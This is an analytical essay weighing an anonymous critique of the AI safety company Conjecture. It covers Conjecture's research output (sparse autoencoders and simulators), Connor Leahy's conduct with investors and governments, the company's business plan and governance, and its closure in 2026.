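Whether Omega's advice was right depends more on what a person would learn at Conjecture, and what else they could do, than on the quality of old posts. Omega argued that the company had few experienced researchers and that rapid growth had stretched them. It expected better mentoring in a PhD programme or a machine learning team at a large technology company. Hobbhahn asked several current and former employees, who thought Conjecture would prepare someone better for an alignment career than a non-alignment team at Google. The employees'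 view is plausible for knowledge of alignment, and Omega's is plausible for engineering skill, so the choice depends on which a person lacks. The evidence justified Omega's revised advice that most people should prefer other safety organisations if they had the option, but not its original blanket advice, which made no exception for people who believed in CoEm.

### Did the company grow too fast?

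Omega compared Conjecture to a start-up that hires before it has a product people want. In a larger team, managers spend more time managing and staff defend the projects they were hired for, which makes it harder to change course. Omega thought alignment research was even harder to scale than a normal business, because companies learn fairly quickly from customers whether their product works, while alignment researchers get no similar feedback on their ideas. It suggested that Conjecture freeze junior hiring and, more tentatively, shrink its team. It understood that growth had slowed in 2023 mainly because Conjecture couldn't raise enough money.

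Conjecture's retrospective gives this charge some support. In the same post where it admitted so little progress, the company said that limited funding was forcing it to focus on a single agenda and that it was hiring for more than nine roles. Some of those roles were for engineers and security staff, whom a company may need whatever its agenda. One LessWrong commenter thought fast growth made sense because Conjecture wanted to stay slightly behind the most advanced models, which takes engineers. Another replied that fast growth can dilute a founding culture, and that this is dangerous for a company that depends on keeping secrets.

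Conjecture later managed to switch to CoEm, but lost much of a research team in doing so. A smaller company might have lost the same people, though, since they had joined to do interpretability and the work had changed.

### What was it like to work there?

One EA Forum commenter had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked at Conjecture or considered working there, and none were positive. The commenter said that Leahy told the interpretability team to work on CoEm, that most of them left, and that it "wasn't a smooth breakup". Conjecture also cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had already flown to Britain.

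A current employee replied that they enjoyed the job and had grown a lot in it, and that all six colleagues they asked felt the same. A former employee agreed, writing that the work was occasionally intense but the group was impressive, and that they would recommend working there, especially to people in Europe who wanted to work on alignment.

The six answers are weaker evidence than they look. If a third of the employee's 21 colleagues had disliked working there, six picked at random would all have been happy about once in 18 tries. The employee probably did not pick at random, and people may hesitate to complain to a colleague who is about to post the result. The sample also excluded anyone who had already left in frustration.

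The negative stories have the opposite bias, because unhappy people have more reason to talk. This commenter had also already been thinking of writing a critical post, and some of the stories came from people who had only considered working there. Both accounts could easily be accurate if people who disliked the turn to CoEm left because of it and those who stayed were happy with it.

The departures and the cancelled workshop are better evidence than general impressions, because outsiders can check them. The current employee did not dispute either, having expressly declined to comment on the commenter's other points. The departures also undid one defence of the company. Omega had complained that Conjecture lacked a senior technical expert, and a LessWrong commenter had replied by naming Beren Millidge. This commenter then learned that Millidge had recently left, and took this as a bad sign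 about turnover.

### What became of sparse autoencoders?

The method in Conjecture's original report was far from a practical tool. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* notes that it worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. A small follow-up on a language model with six very narrow layers gave more encouraging results. The replication confirmed the result on artificial data and released its code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. Outsiders had to rebuild the experiment before they could extend it, which supports part of Omega's complaint about accessibility.

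The method then spread quickly. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues presented *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* at a 2023 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The paper, now listed under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), later appeared in the main programme of ICLR, another leading conference. On automated tests, its features were easier to interpret on average than single neurons or features found by other methods. The method also identified more precisely which features a model used for a given task. Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model in 2023 too, using eight billion data points, and acknowledged the earlier reports as independent work on the same approach.

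Later evidence has made the features look less certain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual quality scores were broadly similar for trained language models and for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A high score therefore can't show on its own that a feature reflects something the model learned. Conjecture's first experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had made the data and knew the right answers, which nobody knows for a real language model. The method can still be useful, but researchers need further tests, such as whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected.

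This history supports Hobbhahn's view of hits-based research more than Omega's view of Conjecture's output. A rough report on toy data led within about two years to a main conference paper and a popular research method, and the 2025 paper still lists it among the method's origins. Omega may have been right that the report was not a workshop paper when it appeared, but that standard was a poor guide to its value. Omega also chose its three representative outputs (the simulators post, the polytope lens and the infohazard policy) from those that excited Conjecture's leaders in the third quarter of 2022, before the report appeared.

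Conjecture deserves some of the credit. It paid the researchers, and it announced faster research cycles and new interpretability results in its retrospective shortly before the report came out. But the central idea answered a question Anthropic had raised, and most of the later work happened elsewhere. Sharkey is the only author the conference paper shares with the original report. Conjecture's leaders moved the company away from interpretability just as one of its projects in the field began to succeed. A hits-based lab has to recognise its hits as well as produce them, and Conjecture produced this one but did not recognise it.

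### What became of the simulators idea?

Janus's idea spread more widely but is harder to assess. Scott Alexander explained it to a general audience in *Janus' Simulators*, and some academic work on alignment has also described GPT models as simulators. The idea is most clearly useful for thinking about chatbots, because it distinguishes the assistant people talk to from the model that produces it.

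A later review on LessWrong argued that the post's central thesis was wrong, because predicting a text is different from simulating whatever produced it. Suppose a document shows a scrambled code, followed by the message that someone scrambled to make it. The writer began with the message, but a model reading from left to right sees the code first and would have to unscramble it, so imitating the writer's steps would not help. A defender replied that the review missed the point of the post, which was that the most advanced AI no longer fitted the old categories, and that this remained true whatever happened inside the model. The reviewer's objection is sound against a literal reading, in which the model runs a small copy of the world, but it is weaker against the distinction between a model and its characters.

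Conjecture has a weaker claim to this idea than to sparse autoencoders. The commenter who knew the founders from EleutherAI said the core of the theory dated from mid-2021 or earlier, before the company existed, and thought another year of work had still not made it technically rigorous. Conjecture gave janus the time to write it up but later counted those months among its mistakes.

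## Were the charges about leadership, investors and the business plan supported?

Omega paid close attention to Leahy's character because he spoke to governments about AI safety, would have to resist investors who wanted more powerful AI, and was the only person who could see all of Conjecture's secret research. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* ranks misrepresentation to outsiders as the most important of the charges against him. That charge rests almost entirely on accounts from people Omega could not name, whereas anyone could check most of the evidence for the lesser charges.

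### The GPT-2 replica

In June 2019 Leahy, then an undergraduate, said he had replicated GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was still holding back. His model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), as many as the full GPT-2, but it predicted text much less well. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ))

Here N is the number of words in a test text, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it. A perplexity of 44 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 44 equally likely words, so lower is better. Omega compared scores on WikiText2, a standard test set.

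| Model | Perplexity on WikiText2 |
|---|---|
| Leahy's replica (1.5 billion parameters) | 43.79 |
| Best published result before GPT-2 | 39.14 |
| Smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | 29.41 |
| Full GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 18.34 |

The replica therefore did worse than a GPT-2 model less than a tenth its size. Leahy publicly admitted that his evaluation code was flawed, that he had let training and test data mix, and that he had used metrics whose mathematics he didn't understand. His published samples came from a model about halfway through training. He had assumed that similar hardware and code would produce a similar model, and wrote that he "got cold feet" and "acted rashly".

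Omega gave him credit for the admission and called the project a substantial accomplishment for a student who had built the whole training pipeline himself. It still took the episode as a sign of carelessness and said it hadn't seen his behaviour change dramatically since, but it gave no later example of him overstating a technical result. The charge is accurate, but a mistake he made as a student four years earlier, and corrected himself, is weak evidence of how he ran a company in 2023.

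### Changing his mind about releasing models

Leahy's position on releasing language models changed several times. In July 2019 he published his training code and some smaller models, and planned to release his full replica of GPT-2. Conversations with OpenAI and with Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped persuade him to wait. He released it that November, a week after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. By June 2021 he was arguing that releases help alignment, because much safety research needs large models that few people can train. EleutherAI released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in February 2022 and hoped to match GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Five months later Conjecture published an infohazard policy stricter than Omega would have advised.

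One reader called this a poor criticism that made the rest of the post less credible. The reader argued that changing your mind in response to evidence is good, and that people will stop doing it publicly if others hold it against them. Omega answered that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation. It offered a charitable reading, that he expressed himself more strongly than he felt, and a cynical one, that his views followed his incentives, since openness earned money and status at EleutherAI and secrecy suited the more cautious people he worked with later.

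Omega's post weakens the charge of inconsistency by using the same event in two ways. It praises Leahy for delaying the 2019 release, as proof that he listens to arguments, and then counts that delay as part of his inconsistency. His later change also looks less extreme on inspection, because a person can consistently favour publishing models well behind the leading ones while keeping secret any method that would improve the leading ones.

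New evidence also emerged between GPT-NeoX and the infohazard policy. In March 2022, DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that developers could get much better results from the same computing power by training smaller networks on more data. That gave people a reason to worry more about small models and published training methods. Conjecture's formal reply described the earlier debate as one about small open models "pre-Chinchilla", but it is unclear whether Chinchilla was why Leahy changed his position. Omega was right that he had explained himself too little, and another commenter sensibly said they couldn't tell whether he had updated on evidence or was just inconsistent.

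### EleutherAI and Stability AI

EleutherAI's connection to Stability AI is well documented. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, was active on EleutherAI's chat server and, as Omega understood it, recruited much of his first team there. Stability credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, and its language model, StableLM, in April 2023. Stability also supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and for a time employed key EleutherAI staff. In February 2023 Mostaque said that EleutherAI "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities at Stability and the alignment people at Conjecture.

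Omega concluded that Leahy had contributed to race dynamics. Stability had raised $100 million, called itself an AGI lab and released most of its work openly, which would make any future moratorium harder to enforce. Omega also reported that several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control. CoreWeave, which gave EleutherAI computing power, later sold access to its models.

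It is much harder to show that any of this sped up AI progress. Omega acknowledged that Stability had not made many algorithmic advances. A commenter asked for evidence that more competitors mean faster progress, since training a leading model takes a lot of capital and rival firms split it. The commenter pointed to Bell Labs, where concentrated research drove much of the progress in information technology. This argument applies less to open releases, which let others build on a model without paying to train it. But these releases also helped safety research. Academics used EleutherAI's GPT-J to study how language models store facts, and Omega counted this in EleutherAI's favour.

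Leahy was one of three founders of EleutherAI and led it when many of these ties formed, so he has some responsibility for what came of them. The record shows that EleutherAI helped Stability get started, but not how much later or weaker Stability would have been without it. Omega itself rated Conjecture's contribution to the AI race far below that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What investors heard

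Omega worried that Leahy tells people whatever story they will find most compelling. An experienced technical safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, whereas its main focus was safety. When challenged, Omega said it had several sources who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations.

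Current and former staff had told Marius Hobbhahn otherwise. They said Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce existential risk, and as far as Hobbhahn knew, every investor understood what they were investing in. He added that people who invest their own money often care about more than profit, and that the investors he knew of seemed fairly sympathetic to safety. Rohin Shah found both positions reasonable, but thought it fair to assume by default that venture capitalists want profit. Omega noted that one backer, Nat Friedman, had publicly expressed scepticism about safety and strongly favoured open source, which fit oddly with Conjecture's secrecy.

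Omega then narrowed its claim. It accepted that Leahy had mentioned alignment to investors, since denying it would have been absurd when the company's plans were public. It now said only that the pitch made the company seem focused mainly on products, and it allowed that he might have been more open with some investors than with others. This narrower charge is compatible with nearly everything Hobbhahn's contacts said.

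The narrower claim is plausible, and the commenter who had heard negative stories about working at Conjecture shared the concern about honesty. That commenter may have heard it from the same people Omega did, so this may not be independent confirmation. Founders routinely stress different parts of a plan to different audiences. This becomes deception if an investor would have refused the deal after hearing the version given to safety funders, and no investor said so publicly in this exchange. Pitch decks from both kinds of meeting would have been much better evidence than people's recollections.

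### What governments heard

Omega had also heard that Conjecture presented itself to governments as experts with stature in AI safety "when in reality they are not", and that its outreach was losing goodwill among policymakers. Omega considered Conjecture less expert than Redwood, ARC or the alignment teams at the large labs, mainly because it thought Conjecture's research was poor.

Erik, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought this was the wrong test. In his view, a government adviser on AI safety should have thought hard about the problem, have intelligent things to say about it, know the range of opinion in the field and understand AI in general. He judged from Leahy's talks and podcasts that Leahy did decently on all of these, and guessed that the number of people who were clearly more expert was closer to 10 than to 100. He also disliked ranking people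 by employer, because some researchers at his own centre hardly thought about safety at all. He wrote that it would be bad to present views that are controversial in the field as settled, but that Omega didn't seem to be alleging that. Omega answered that it had meant to compare Conjecture with the alignment leaders and researchers at the other organisations, and called the original wording a typo.

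Erik's argument handles the question of expertise well, since briefing a minister takes different skills from writing a good paper. It leaves open whether Leahy claimed a standing among his colleagues that he didn't have. Nobody outside the meetings could tell. As JWS pointed out, Omega's authors, their sources and the policymakers were all anonymous. Another commenter asked whether the sources were parliamentary aides, policy staff at DeepMind or random people from a chat server, and cited a recent announcement in which policymakers had at least paid lip service to alignment. Omega replied that it trusted its sources' integrity and that readers should ask people they themselves trusted, which is reasonable advice for readers with contacts in the field but not much help to others.

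Omega also thought Conjecture's message might be alarmist and damage the credibility of existential risk, closing off opportunities for others. Omega's defenders appealed to the "unilateralist's curse". If any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member will take it even when most of the others think it harmful. One reader replied that alarm might be the right response to an alarming situation, and that the EA community had itself been responsible for the worst cases of the curse by supporting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The curse is a reason to consult others before approaching a government, but it can't justify indefinite silence from the most worried people, because that leaves the subject to companies with products to sell.

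### The business plan

Conjecture had said that being a for-profit company would let it raise money quickly while keeping its freedom to do alignment research. Omega doubted that this could last, for reasons that build on one another:

1. Investors want returns, and many of Conjecture's backers, as far as Omega knew, had little interest in alignment. To raise more money, the company would have to show them a route to profit.
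2. It planned to build products on its own language models. A successful product would attract more investment into AI generally.
3. A competitor could copy the product and run it on a stronger model, for instance by paying OpenAI for access.
4. Conjecture would then have to train leading models itself, which feeds the race, or buy access from a rival, which funds the race.

Verbalize seemed to fit the pattern because it already had several competitors, such as Otter and Fireflies. Omega accepted that a product might be an exception if it were technically complex or had another barrier to entry. It invited Conjecture to share any plan for such a product with investors and safety researchers.

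The pressure is real, but the last step is less forced than the argument implies. A company in that position can also stay small, find customers who care more about reliability than raw ability, or close. Buying access to a rival's model is also much less harmful than training one, because a small customer adds very little to OpenAI's revenue. On the first step, Omega understood that the founders held most of the votes and investors owned about a third of the company, so investors couldn't order a change of direction. Their leverage was that they could withhold money from the next funding round. This makes the dispute over the pitch more important, because investors who knew they were backing a safety company would have had less reason to withhold money when it behaved like one.

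Omega had heard that Conjecture tried to raise a Series B, a later round of start-up funding, from EA-aligned investors who would support it as an alignment research organisation. The round largely failed, and Omega says the company then turned more towards venture capital. If the round ran into late 2022, its failure is weak evidence about Conjecture's quality, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November and EA lost one of its largest funders.

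### Springing governance

As a remedy, Omega proposed "springing governance". The founders would keep control at first, but their votes would pass to a board of outside advisers at a set trigger, such as a certain valuation, a certain total investment or signs that AGI was imminent. The founders and investors would keep their financial shares. Omega wanted EA funders to make any future money conditional on a governance structure at least as strong as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, a non-profit controlled a company with capped profits, while Anthropic reportedly had an outside committee with power over its board.

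A commenter found the choice of OpenAI absurd. Omega answered that it had concerns about both companies, but that Conjecture lacked even the safeguards they had. The commenter replied that OpenAI's charter was "a laughing stock" and that its rules had not stopped the company from creating a for-profit arm when its leaders saw that they could make money.

Events that November supported the commenter's view. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the votes to remove him but not enough practical power to keep him out. Springing governance has the same weakness, since outsiders would take over just when staff and investors had the most to lose. It also needs a trigger that nobody can dispute, such as a valuation. "Signs that AGI is imminent" would invite an argument at the worst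 possible time. Still, Conjecture could have adopted the proposal in 2023 with little sacrifice and used it to answer doubts about its motives.

### Conjecture's formal reply

Conjecture's leaders did not address these points one by one. They wrote that the draft contained inaccuracies, criticised strategies they had dropped, and obscured private conversations so much that they could not respond properly. They also complained that it included nothing positive about Leahy and used mistakes he had admitted as evidence of "low-integrity" behaviour.

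Conjecture also accused Omega of a breach of confidence. In August 2022 it had discussed its plans on a Slack channel with the FTX Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, and about 15 regrantors, people the fund trusted to give out its money. Conjecture believed that most of the critique came from this channel, and that either someone had leaked the material or one of the authors had taken part in the discussion. It called the discussion a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone, and offered to publish it if the other participants agreed.

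Omega replied that over 90% of the post came from public information and from its own views, which it had formed partly in conversations with Conjecture and others in the field. It said the growth figures and the conversation it had removed from the draft might have come from the channel, but the claims about misrepresentation had other sources. Much of the published post does cite public material, which supports Omega's claim about quantity. But the percentage includes Omega's opinions, and it counts a perplexity score and an allegation of dishonesty equally, although the allegation could do the company far more damage and readers could not check it. Omega also never said whether either author had been in the channel. It may have feared identifying itself, but readers would want to know this when judging its independence.

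Conjecture in turn accused Omega of blaming the wrong people for the race to build superintelligence. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were racing because they wanted to, not because the market forced them, and that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban. It objected that Omega recommended jobs at these labs, none of whose leaders had joined Leahy in signing the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful models. Conjecture suspected that its criticism of the EA movement's support for the labs was "bleeding into reputational accusations". Some readers agreed that Conjecture deserved credit for campaigning to stop frontier development.

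Omega shared many of these concerns, but said they had no influence on the critique and did not excuse Conjecture. That is right about the charges of dishonesty, because a company can be correct about OpenAI and still mislead its investors. The counter-charge is a stronger objection to Omega's career advice. Omega recommended the labs' alignment teams and not their capabilities teams, but alignment teams still give their employers expertise and a better reputation.

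Conjecture's reply also bears on Omega's complaint that the company took feedback badly. Omega had written that Conjecture's leaders tended to answer critics with many counter-arguments that missed the point, and that some staff hinted that critics had ulterior motives. In the reply, Conjecture did question Omega's motives and left most of the charges unanswered. But it also offered a public debate and proposed a standard questionnaire for every AI organisation about its plans, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would not do. Omega declined the debate for lack of time.

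### What happened from 2023 to 2026

Omega thought Conjecture would likely stall on its products and then decide to scale up language models, contributing to the AI race. The scaling apparently did not happen. Conjecture is not known to have trained a frontier model, and the roughly $10 million it raised in 2022 would not have paid for one. Because of its secrecy rules, outsiders can't rule out smaller projects.

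The founders' public position moved further from scaling. In their December 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour attacked gaining capabilities by "shoveling more data into the GPUs", and criticised technology companies for opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made AI developers liable for damage above $500 million. They also mocked the kind of growth that venture capitalists like to fund, which is unusual for a company that depends on their money. Omega had warned that Leahy might reverse himself again on openness, but his public statements, at least on AI risk, were consistent from 2023 onwards.

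The first half of the forecast is harder to judge. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and stepped down as chief executive. The company had operated for about four years without a widely known commercial success, which fits Omega's doubts about its products. But Leahy had also been turning towards politics. In a discussion of the 2024 roadmap, he told readers that no amount of technical alignment research would matter unless something stopped reckless developers, and that he did most of his governance work through ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit he advised. He became its US director in 2026. Conjecture apparently never adopted springing governance or anything like it. This probably made no difference, because the company never reached the size at which the votes would have moved.

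Leahy's policy work grew well beyond what Omega had criticised. He spoke at the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, having told the press he feared it would achieve little, and later testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, and links to a December 2025 *Guardian* report that scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful systems. These invitations and endorsements make it unlikely that he did lasting damage to the cause among politicians in general. They can't show how particular officials felt about Conjecture after a meeting in 2022 or 2023, and a politician may support regulation despite a clumsy advocate.
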